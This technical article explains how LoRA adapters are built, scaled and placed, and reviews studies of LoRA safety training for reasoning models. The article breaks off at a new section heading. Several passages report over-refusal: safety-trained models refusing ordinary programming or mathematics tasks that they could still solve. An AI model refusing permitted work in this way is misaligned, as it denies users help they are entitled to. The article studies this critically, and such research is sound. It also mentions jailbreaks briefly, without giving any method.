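# Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for multi-objective alignment, and the limits of its control

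## How a LoRA update is built, placed and scaled

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of fine-tuning a large neural network while keeping its original weights fixed. Training fits a pair of much smaller matrices for each chosen weight matrix, and the network adds their product to the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA*, as a way to adapt models the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, using fewer computing resources. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), a survey for signal-processing engineers, calls it the de facto standard for fine-tuning with limited resources.

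LoRA was originally meant to save memory, but it also interests AI safety researchers because an update sits in known matrices, can be made stronger or weaker, and can be removed. They might hope to use one to change a single behaviour, such as how a model answers a request for help with a crime, without affecting anything else the model does. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on how the update is built, placed and scaled.

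### The model and its training

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks, usually called layers. Each layer takes in one vector of numbers per token, changes it and passes it on. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP, or feed-forward network) then works on each position separately.

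Most of a model's weights are in the matrices that multiply these vectors. Li and colleagues count six per layer in GPT-3: the query, key, value and output projections in attention, and an up-projection and a down-projection in the MLP. Many newer models, including Llama, have a third MLP matrix. The MLP applies a nonlinear function between its projections, meaning one whose output is not proportional to its input.

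Two kinds of training recur in work on alignment. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with example responses and makes the model more likely to produce those responses. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which falls as the model gives each correct token a higher probability. If the examples are refusals, SFT trains refusal.

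Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a rater preferred one response to the other. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model called the reference model. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score responses, which DPO does not need. Either approach can produce a LoRA update, because LoRA restricts the form of the weight change but does not specify the loss.

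Multi-objective alignment means getting one model to meet several standards of conduct at once. A developer may want it to refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, tell the truth, and do mathematics as well as before. This is difficult because training for one goal often changes how well the model meets another. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of specialised ability from safety training the "utility-alignment tax".

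Their experiments also show that a model's safety depends heavily on the training data. Across seven base models, those given LoRA updates trained only on professional material (medicine and law, for example) complied with 69.8% of harmful prompts. When safety examples were mixed into the same material, the figure was 1.4%. The base models had no habit of refusing harmful prompts before this training, and the professional material alone did not teach them to refuse.

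### Two thin matrices

Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small whole number that the user picks, often 8 or 16, and α is a constant that the user also picks before training. An input vector x comes out of the matrix as W₀x + (α/r)BAx. On the added path, A compresses the k numbers of x into r numbers, and B spreads those r numbers back over d outputs. Whatever the update does to the output, it does through that bottleneck. The trained Bs and As from one run together make up an adapter.

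For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning (training that may change every weight) adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. At r = 8, B and A together hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. This count is proportional to the rank, so at r = 2048 B and A would hold as many numbers as the matrix they modify.

LoRA cuts computation by less than it cuts the number of trained parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts the multiplications for a square matrix of width N. Full fine-tuning needs about 3N² per token: N² to run the matrix forwards, N² to pass the error signal back through it, and N² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for its own matrices. For the matrix above, the total is 67% of the full amount. Hugging Face's software guide to reproducing the study, also titled *LoRA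 Without Regret*, gives the same figure. By this count, LoRA saves more operations in the backward pass than it adds in the forward pass. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, write that LoRA adds operations in training as well as in use, which is true of the forward pass but not, by this count, of training as a whole.

Hu and colleagues guessed that training so few numbers is enough because the change a model needs for a new task has low rank, even though the weights themselves do not. Their evidence came from GPT-3 with adapters on the query and value matrices. Its accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64. They did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task, and named a task in a language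 absent from pre-training as a likely exception.

A is usually initialized with small random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so training starts from exactly the original model. The gradient for A, which determines how A is updated, contains B as a factor, so it is zero on the first step and only B changes. A starts to change once B is nonzero. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

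Some variants initialize B and A differently. PiSSA, for instance, builds them from the largest components of W₀, then subtracts their initial product from the frozen matrix to keep the starting model unchanged. Removing the adapter therefore leaves the reduced matrix, and recovering W₀ requires adding the initial product back.

With the standard initialization, software can restore the original model exactly by keeping B and A separate from W₀ and skipping the added path. Alternatively, a user can compute W′ once and store it in place of W₀. The merged model runs as fast as an unmodified one, and subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W₀, up to rounding. Hu and colleagues saw this as a way to switch a deployed model between tasks. Their GPT-3 adapters took about 35 megabytes each, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model, so a hundred adapted versions needed about 354 gigabytes of storage instead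 of 35 terabytes. If the adapters are kept unmerged, one server can apply different adapters to different users' requests in the same batch.

### What α and r do to the size of the update

Doubling the rank r while keeping α fixed doubles the number of trainable parameters and halves the multiplier α/r. With α = 16, raising r from 8 to 16 lowers the multiplier from 2 to 1.

LoRA divides BA by r because BA is a sum of r pieces, each a column of B times a row of A. Thinking Machines Lab points out that every piece starts from the same random distribution and so has the same expected first step. Dividing the sum by r turns it into an average, whose expected size does not depend on r. In the lab's runs, learning curves for different ranks were so close early in training that the researchers suspected a bug was causing their code to ignore the rank. They also found that the best learning rate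 (the size of each training step) changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argues that dividing the update by r shrinks it too much. One step of plain gradient descent is enough to follow the argument, where γ is the multiplier, η is the learning rate and G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use on W₀.

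- B starts at zero, and its gradient is γGAᵀ, so after one step B = −ηγGAᵀ.
- The matrix that LoRA adds is therefore γBA = −ηγ²GAᵀA.
- A has r random rows, so AᵀA is on average proportional to r.

The size of the update is therefore proportional to γ²r. Setting γ = α/r makes this α²/r, so doubling the rank halves the update, while setting γ = α/√r makes it α² at any rank. Kalajdzievski proves a more general version of this result for very large ranks and calls the method with γ = α/√r rank-stabilized LoRA.

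The accompanying experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples at ranks from 4 to 2048. When the update was scaled by α/r, the final loss was about the same at every rank, and the gradients shrank as the rank rose. Higher ranks did better when the update was scaled by α/√r.

These two accounts look contradictory, but they differ mostly in the optimizer. Adam, which nearly everyone uses for language models, rescales each parameter's step to roughly the learning rate, so a smaller gradient does not by itself mean a smaller step. One of the two factors of γ in the derivation then drops out. The size of the first step is therefore proportional to γr, and setting γ proportional to 1/r keeps that step the same size as r changes.

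Kalajdzievski's main experiment used a version of Adam, but at a single learning rate of 0.00005, which is low compared with later sweeps. The paper also reports trying several learning rates at rank 4, none of which performed as well as high-rank rsLoRA. This is good evidence that capacity mattered, but it does not show that a high-rank adapter scaled by α/r would still have done worse at a larger learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate for every condition and found that high-rank adapters scaled by α/r matched full fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data.

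Other researchers tie α to the rank. He and colleagues pass on the advice to set α = 2r, because a constant α may leave a high-rank adapter using only a few of its directions. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, set α = r, so that the multiplier is always 1 and there is one thing fewer to tune. The conventions drift a long way apart as the rank grows:

| Rule | Multiplier at r = 8 | At r = 64 | At r = 256 |
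|---|---|---|---|
| α/r with α fixed at 16 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| α/√r with α fixed at 16 (Kalajdzievski) | 5.66 | 2 | 1 |
| α/r with α = r (Lee and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α/r with α = 2r (He and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At any one rank, all four rules are equivalent to different choices of α. The choice of rule matters only when someone changes the rank and keeps the same rule. So an experiment that compares a rank-8 adapter with a rank-256 adapter "at the same settings" may also have changed the strength of the update by a factor of 32, or not at all, depending on the rule.

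### α, the learning rate and λ

Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it. They explained that, with Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate if the initialization is scaled to match.

Thinking Machines Lab analyzes how training depends on four settings, which are α, the initial size of A, and the learning rates of A and B. Under Adam, doubling α and halving B's learning rate leaves training unchanged, ignoring a tiny constant in Adam's formula. But most software uses one learning rate for both matrices, so halving it to offset a doubled α also slows A, which then takes twice as many steps to move away from its random start. The early part of the learning curve stays the same, but the later part can differ. According to the lab, only two combinations of the settings matter. The product of α, A's initial size and B's learning rate determines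 how fast the model changes at first. The ratio of A's initial size to its learning rate determines how long A stays close to where it began.

All of this concerns α during training. An adapter weight, λ, is a different thing. It multiplies a finished adapter:

W′ = W₀ + λ(α/r)BA.

The adapter acts as trained at λ = 1 and is off at λ = 0. At λ = 0.5, every entry of the added matrix is half as large. A negative λ changes the weights in the opposite direction. When a user combines several adapters, each can have its own λ.

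Changing α before training leads to a different B and A, because each training step depends on the model that the previous steps produced. Changing λ after training leaves B and A as they are, so training with half the α will generally give a different model from running a finished adapter at half strength. α and λ are easy to confuse because they appear side by side in the formula, and because editing the stored α of a finished adapter has the same arithmetic effect as changing λ.

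### Where to put adapters, and how fast to train them

Placement is the choice of which layers, and which matrices within them, receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, for simplicity and to save parameters. On GPT-3, they compared ways of dividing 18 million adapter parameters among these matrices. On the database task, rank 8 on the query matrices alone scored 70.4%, while rank 4 on the query and value matrices and rank 2 on all four kinds both scored 73.7%. Lower-rank updates to several kinds of matrix thus worked better than a higher-rank update to one kind. They left the MLP for later work, and much of the field followed them in adapting only attention.

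Current advice is nearly the opposite. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters learned clearly worse than MLP-only adapters, and that adding attention to the MLP brought no further gain. MLP adapters have more parameters at the same rank because the MLP matrices are larger, so the lab also compared adapters of similar size. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) still did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128 (0.24 billion).

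The same ordering held on a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the MLP weights, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. QLoRA, an earlier study of LoRA on compressed models, also found that adapting attention alone worked worst, though it found some benefit in adapting both attention and the MLPs. The lab recommends adapting every layer, especially the MLPs. It tentatively suggests that the matrices with the most parameters dominate the gradient, so an adapter that leaves them out cannot reproduce full fine-tuning even at the start of training.

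The 2026 surveys are less directive about placement. Li and colleagues describe the target layers as an option the user specifies. Lee and colleagues held placement fixed in all their runs and list this as a limitation.

This advice has a large gap for multi-objective work, because Thinking Machines Lab scored placements by how well the model learned the task it was training on and did not measure the effect on other behaviours. The placement that lets a model learn refusal fastest could also do the most damage to its mathematics. Someone who wants a contained change might accept slower learning to get less interference, but separate experiments would be needed to show whether any placement allows this.

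There is more agreement on the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8. The lab's anecdotal evidence suggests that runs of under about a hundred steps need a ratio nearer fifteen, probably because B starts at zero and the adapter takes time to have much effect. The lab has no satisfactory theory for the factor of ten. Its best attempt predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4096 and the lab's α of 32.

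Two large re-tests in 2026 showed how much results in the LoRA literature depend on the learning rate. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that proposed or studied improved versions of LoRA and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. They re-ran nine improved versions and plain LoRA, sweeping the learning rate for each, and the best scores were mostly within one or two percentage points of each other.

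He and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants and reached much the same result. In their test on school mathematics, the LoRA-GA variant scored 64.1% and plain LoRA scored 52.8% at a learning rate of 0.000001. At 0.0001, plain LoRA scored 75.5%, and the best variant scored less than 0.1 percentage points higher.

The best learning rate also depends on the batch size, the number of examples per training step. For plain LoRA on Google's small Gemma-3-1B model, Lee and colleagues found that the best rate was 0.0002 with batches of 16 and about 0.0011 with batches of 128. With batches of 64, mathematics accuracy fell from 20.5% at the best rate to 1.5% at a rate about six times higher.

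Comparing adapters by their side effects can mislead in the same way. A run with too low a learning rate will disturb other behaviours very little because it has changed the model very little. One placement or rank may appear to protect a model's reasoning only because the adapter learned the intended behaviour less thoroughly than the alternative did, so that is the first thing to check.

The one well-established effect of rank is that it limits how much an adapter can learn. In supervised training, Thinking Machines Lab found that low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning for a certain number of steps and then fell behind, with higher ranks falling behind later. Reinforcement learning provides far less information, roughly one bit per attempt when the only feedback is whether the answer was right. The lab's run on competition mathematics used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each,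 so it provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning. Researchers have since tried rank 1 for safety training too. "Low rank" describes each matrix separately, so even a rank-1 adapter has a lot of capacity when applied across a whole model.

### A rank-one update by hand

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. If α = 1, the multiplier is also 1, and the update adds b(a·x) to the matrix's output for input x. The number a·x measures how far x points along a, and the output moves along b.

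Suppose inputs have two coordinates, a = (1, 0), and b has length 1. The input (1, 0) gives a·x = 1, so its output shifts by 1. The input (0.6, 0.8) has the same length but points only partly along a, so its output shifts by 0.6. The output for (0, 1) does not shift at all. This kind of update therefore affects inputs differently, depending on their overlap with a.

Halving λ reduces the shifts from 1 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.3. The first input still moves 5/3 times as far as the second, as it does at any nonzero λ, because λ multiplies both shifts. Higher ranks add more pairs of a and b, which allows a more complex pattern of shifts, but λ still scales the whole pattern without changing its proportions.

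Suppose (1, 0) represents a request to build a weapon, (0.6, 0.8) a chemistry student's question, and b pushes towards refusal. Lowering λ to avoid refusing the student also weakens the push towards refusing the weapon request by the same fraction.

The effects on behaviour do not keep this proportion, because later layers are nonlinear. If a later unit passes on only the part of a shift above 0.4, the two inputs produce 0.6 and 0.2 at λ = 1, but 0.1 and 0 at λ = 0.5. Halving the adapter cuts the effect on the first input to a sixth and eliminates the effect on the second, which is the desired result in the story above. A different unit might pass shifts on unchanged up to a maximum of 0.5. The full-strength adapter then gives 0.5 for both inputs, and the halved one gives 0.5 and 0.3. Real models contain many such functions, and their final choice of words can flip from compliance to refusal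 on a small change in probability.

When two successive matrices both have adapters, the second receives inputs that the first has already altered, so their combined effect includes a λ² term even without any nonlinear function. The only way to learn how λ = 0.5 affects refusals or mathematical performance is to run the model at that setting and measure both.

Training determines a and b. Hu and colleagues examined a trained rank-4 update to a query matrix halfway up GPT-3. The update's size was 6.91, while the original matrix's size along the same directions was 0.32. The update had amplified, about twentyfold, directions that the model already had but made little use of. If this one matrix is typical, that is a reason for caution about separating objectives cleanly, since a direction learned in pre-training may well serve several purposes at once.

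Before training, a user can choose which layers and which matrices within them receive an adapter, and set the rank and α. After training, the user can set λ. These settings control where the weights may change, in how many directions and how strongly, but a user cannot specify a behaviour or a class of inputs with them. Those depend on the training examples, the loss and the directions the optimizer finds.

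## Teaching reasoning models to refuse with LoRA

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long series of reasoning steps before they answer. This training makes them better at mathematics, science and programming, but often also makes them more willing to help with harmful requests. Developers therefore usually add safety training afterwards, which can undo some of the improvement in reasoning. This safety training is a good test for LoRA because it should teach the model to refuse harmful requests while preserving its reasoning, and standard benchmarks exist for both.

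### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave this loss of reasoning its name. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, making five passes (epochs) through 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

They compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled themselves, every example contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about why the request is a problem before refusing.

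The reasoning benchmarks were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four choices) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 unseen harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, according to an automatic moderation model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
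| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse than Qwen-32B-Instruct, which never had the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

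Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other reasoning models built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, which they tested only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by 15.2 points and LIMO-32B's by 14.6. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1.0 point, perhaps because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so the text resembled what the smaller one would write. But it also improved that model's safety less, lowering its harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8.1 points without making it safer, as its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5.

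*SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. If performance stays level or rises, the tax is zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes coding and conversation, and describes the loss as inevitable.

The idea is older than reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to 2021 work on an "alignment tax" and lists several remedies that researchers have tried since. Some involve building better safety data, and one freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning, whereas LoRA freezes all the original parameters.

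Accuracy is a flawed measure of this tax because benchmarks mark refusals as wrong answers. DirectRefusal contains only harmful questions, each paired with a refusal after six words of thought, so it doesn't show the model when to think for longer or when to answer. A model trained on it could learn to refuse mathematics problems it can still solve, which would lower its score just as forgetting the mathematics would. Huang and colleagues did not distinguish between refusals and lost ability as causes of lower scores.

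### Replacing full fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and supervised fine-tuning but trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model. Earlier work had suggested that a few directions in a model's weights or activations largely control refusal. If so, a very small update should be enough to teach refusal, and full fine-tuning might be damaging reasoning by needlessly changing many other directions.

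The experiments used three models that DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the output of R1, its large reasoning model: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. By default, the adapter had rank 1 and an α of 16, and was applied only to the MLP matrices. Full fine-tuning ran for 5 epochs and LoRA for 10, with the model saved and tested after every epoch.

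To measure safety, the paper used StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, and BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. Another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the responses. The text defines the safety score as the share of responses judged harmful, but the graphs treat higher scores as safer. This report follows the graphs. StrongREJECT is the more demanding test because DirectRefusal's questions come from a version of BeaverTails.

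The four reasoning benchmarks were AIME 2024, GPQA, and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The models answered each question eight times, and the score was the average share of correct answers.

In all three models, LoRA reached about the same safety as full fine-tuning on both safety benchmarks and kept reasoning close to the original model's level. The paper gives these results in graphs, without a table of scores. It describes small losses for the 14B model on programming and the 8B model on AIME, and an appendix mentions a small gap for the 14B model on AIME as well. The 7B model improved across the reasoning tasks, which is hard to attribute to training on refusals.

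*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper, describes a general pattern in which LoRA preserves more of a model's existing abilities but learns less of the new task. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters, however, learned to refuse to about the same degree as the fully fine-tuned models. For this task, at least, LoRA seems to have protected reasoning without learning less.

The size of LoRA's advantage is uncertain because both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning does. If that holds here, the shared rate was much higher for full fine-tuning, relative to what it needs, than for LoRA. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have reached the same safety with less damage, but that comparison is missing.

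The training lengths also differed by more than the epoch counts suggest. For the 7B and 8B models, the hardware settings imply batches of eight examples in full fine-tuning and four with LoRA. If each batch led to one update, LoRA took four times as many steps in total. LoRA also produced ten saved checkpoints, compared with five for full fine-tuning, so it had more chances to produce one with a good combination of safety and reasoning.

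### How small the adapter can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter on the 14B model. They compared the versions by their Pareto frontiers, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. This is a sensible way to deal with the "doing less" problem, because it compares reasoning at similar levels of safety. But they picked the frontier using the same benchmark scores that they reported, so some checkpoints will have made it by luck. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

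Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Higher ranks gave the adapter more capacity to learn but brought no clear benefit.

**Projections.** Adapting both attention and the MLP gave a similar frontier to adapting the MLP alone. Within the MLP, adapting only the up-projection did about as well as adapting all three matrices, and better on the two programming benchmarks. Adapting only the gate projection or only the down-projection did worse.

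The model has 48 layers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman put rank-1 adapters on the up-projections of 16 of them at a time: layers 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40. The middle group did best. On AIME and GPQA it matched an adapter applied to all 48 layers, and on programming it was slightly behind. The early and late groups were noticeably worse.

The last two comparisons are better controlled than the first. They are matched-capacity controls, which compare placements with exactly the same number of trainable parameters, so differences in adapter size cannot explain the results. The up- and gate projections have the same shape, and the down-projection has the transposed shape, so rank-1 adapters on the three have equal parameter counts. The parameter counts also match across the three groups of layers. By contrast, an adapter on the middle 16 up-projections has only a ninth as many parameters as one on every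 MLP matrix in the model.

The case for the middle layers in particular is weaker. The middle group shares four layers with the early group and eight with the late group. All three groups are also unbroken blocks, so sixteen layers spread through the model might have done just as well. Work on preference tuning in the middle of a model provides separate evidence on this.

The result for the projections also complicates the authors' explanation of why rank 1 is enough. They cite evidence that a single direction in the model's internal activity can control refusal. To see the difficulty, write the MLP's output for an input x as

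W_down[f(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where f is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A rank-1 update to W_down adds some multiple of one fixed vector b to this output. That is very close to pushing the model along a single refusal direction, and yet it did noticeably worse.

A rank-1 update to W_up works differently. With the multiplier α/r folded into b, it changes the output by

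(a·x) W_down[f(W_gate x) ⊙ b].

The gate's values depend on x, so the direction of this change does too. One rank-1 adapter on an up-projection can therefore push different inputs in different directions, and every adapted layer has one. The success of rank-1 LoRA shows that refusal needs very few trained parameters, but it is much weaker evidence that refusal is a single direction.

### What full fine-tuning changes

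Xue and Mirzasoleiman also examined how full fine-tuning had changed the 14B model's weights. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, and the size of each piece is called a singular value. The ordinary rank counts every nonzero piece, however small. After full fine-tuning, nearly all the singular values are nonzero, so the rank is uninformative.

Stable rank takes the sizes into account. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, then

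stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

A matrix with ten equal singular values has a stable rank of 10. If one value is 1 and the other nine are 0.1, the stable rank is 1.09, because the largest value accounts for nearly all of the sum of squares. A LoRA update's stable rank cannot exceed its ordinary rank, so a rank-1 adapter has a stable rank of exactly 1.

For the fully fine-tuned 14B model, the stable rank of the weight change was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over dozens of directions to learn something that LoRA learned with one per matrix. This is consistent with the idea that most of the change was unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the unnecessary part also damaged reasoning. Researchers could test this by keeping only the largest component of each full update and checking whether the model still refuses and whether it regains its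 mathematical ability.

### A linear model of forgetting

To explain when LoRA should work, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyze a much simpler problem. The "model" is a single matrix W, and each task is a linear regression, which means predicting a vector y from a vector x with W. A base task stands for reasoning and a fine-tuning task stands for safety. Each task has a matrix Θ of correct weights and a signal subspace, the set of input directions that determine the right answer. All other input directions contain only weak noise. The loss of W on a task is

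L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖P⊥W‖²,

where s is the strength of the signal and σ the strength of the noise. P keeps the part of a matrix that acts on the signal subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes any response to noise. Both tasks are scaled so that a model which always outputs zero has a loss of C.

Training starts from the correct weights for the base task and minimizes the loss on the safety task. The central assumption is that the two tasks' signal subspaces are orthogonal, so no input direction matters to both.

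Under this assumption, the safety data contains only noise in the directions that matter for the base task. Full fine-tuning slowly removes the model's response to these directions. When training converges, the safety loss is zero and the base loss is at least C, so the model does no better on the base task than one that always outputs zero.

LoRA cannot do this, because a rank-r adapter has only r directions to use. Suppose the safety task needs r_ft of them. If r is at least that large, and the safety signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the adapter first fits the safety task. It then spends whatever is left over on cancelling base-task weights, starting with the largest, because this still lowers the safety loss very slightly. The number of leftover directions is the overshoot, Δ = r − r_ft. Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that

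base loss ≤ C · Δ / intdim(Θ_base),

plus a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks. The intrinsic dimension, intdim, is the stable rank of the base task's weights.

If a safety task needs only one direction, a rank-8 adapter has an overshoot of 7. The table gives the bound for overshoots of 1 and 7 at the three intrinsic dimensions that Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated.

| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Bound at Δ = 1 | Bound at Δ = 7 |
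|---|---|---|
| 118.5 | 0.008C | 0.06C |
| 15.5 | 0.06C | 0.45C |
| 1.2 | 0.83C | 5.8C |

The last entry is not a useful bound, because cancelling the base task's weights completely only brings the loss to about C. At an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, a single direction holds 83% of the base task's squared weight, so one surplus direction is enough to ruin the base task. In the simulations, no rank worked for both tasks at an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, a narrow range of ranks worked at 15.5, and a wide range worked at 118.5.

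Too low a rank, by contrast, leaves the safety loss high. The loss is at least C(1 − r/intdim(Θ_ft)), so a rank-1 adapter on a safety task with an intrinsic dimension of 10 has a loss of at least 0.9C. LoRA should therefore do best when the new task is simple and the ability to be protected is spread over many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think refusal is such a task and reasoning is such an ability.

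I would not be too quick to apply this to real models, and the theory's own formulas give one reason.

The forgetting result describes training that has run to convergence. Suppose the signal in the safety data is ten times as strong as the noise, and each step of full fine-tuning removes 10% of the remaining error on the safety task. The speed of learning depends on the square of the strength, so the same step removes only 0.1% of the base-task weights. After 50 steps, the error in the safety weights is down to 0.5% of its starting size, while 95% of the base-task weights remain and the base loss is about 0.002C. In this model, full fine-tuning that stops early does well on both tasks without any limit on rank. The theory does not explain why five epochs did so much damage in practice.

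The orthogonality assumption matters even more, because it rules out most of the ways safety training might interfere with reasoning. A request for help making a poison and a GPQA chemistry question probably depend on much of the same knowledge. If the two subspaces overlap, learning the safety task can change answers on the base task even without overshoot. The theory assumes that safety has its own weight directions, but whether it does is an empirical question.

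### Where the recipe failed, and what went untested

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried the recipe on one model without reasoning training, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety, measured on StrongREJECT, and usefulness, measured on three language-understanding tests (COPA, MultiRC and CB). They took this as support for the theory, arguing that following instructions is probably a simpler ability than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension.

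That may be right, but they did not measure the intrinsic dimension of either ability. The model was also less than a quarter of the size of the smallest reasoning model they used, and the benchmarks were different. Any of these could explain the result. A cleaner test would apply the same recipe to Qwen-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B, which differ only in the reasoning training.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not study jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They argue that stopping jailbreaks usually takes other defences, such as input filters. Their safety results therefore apply to direct requests for harmful things.

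Xue and Mirzasoleiman also did not run a benchmark for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, but an appendix on the programming tests gives some evidence of it. The standard testing software starts each answer with a line announcing a Python script, which pushes the model into writing code. They removed that line, partly because it gave the fully fine-tuned model an unfair advantage. Without it, that model would often refuse to answer.

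So at least some of the safety tax on programming was over-refusal, and the model may still have been able to write the code. The LoRA models' good scores imply that they seldom refused ordinary programming problems. But few programming problems sound dangerous, so these results give little evidence of how the models handle the harder cases, which are harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

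### Rank-1 training that changed almost nothing

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had much less success with rank-1 LoRA in *Steer2Edit*. Their own method edits a model's weights without training. It chooses which parts of the model to change using a steering vector, the difference between the model's average internal activity when it shows some behaviour and when it does not. For comparison, they trained models on the examples that showed the wanted behaviour, using either full fine-tuning or rank-1 LoRA on all the attention and MLP matrices.

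The safety experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and counted refusals under two jailbreak attacks. Full fine-tuning increased refusals, but the models also began refusing harmless questions and became much less useful, especially Mistral. Rank-1 LoRA had a negligible effect, as it did when the goal was to increase truthfulness or to shorten the reasoning of two reasoning models.

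Sun and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of a rank-1 adapter. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results, in which rank-1 adapters on fewer kinds of matrix changed refusal a great deal. Sun and colleagues used small training sets, and Thinking Machines Lab found anecdotally that short LoRA runs need an especially high learning rate. At a rate closer to the one that suits full fine-tuning, a rank-1 adapter might well have done almost nothing.

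The training examples may also have been too familiar to the model to change it much. Sun and colleagues trained on completions that the model itself wrote, the same ones they used to build steering vectors. A model already gives its own refusals a fairly high probability, so training on them has only a weak effect. The DeepSeek models in the other study were trained on refusals they would rarely have written. The tests also differed, since resisting a jailbreak is harder than refusing a plain request.

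The two studies also point to different parts of the model. Sun and colleagues' safety edits worked mainly through a few attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), and editing the MLPs helped much less. But they edited only the MLPs' down-projection, which also did poorly in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test attention on its own.

### Rank 128, with harmless prompts in the training data

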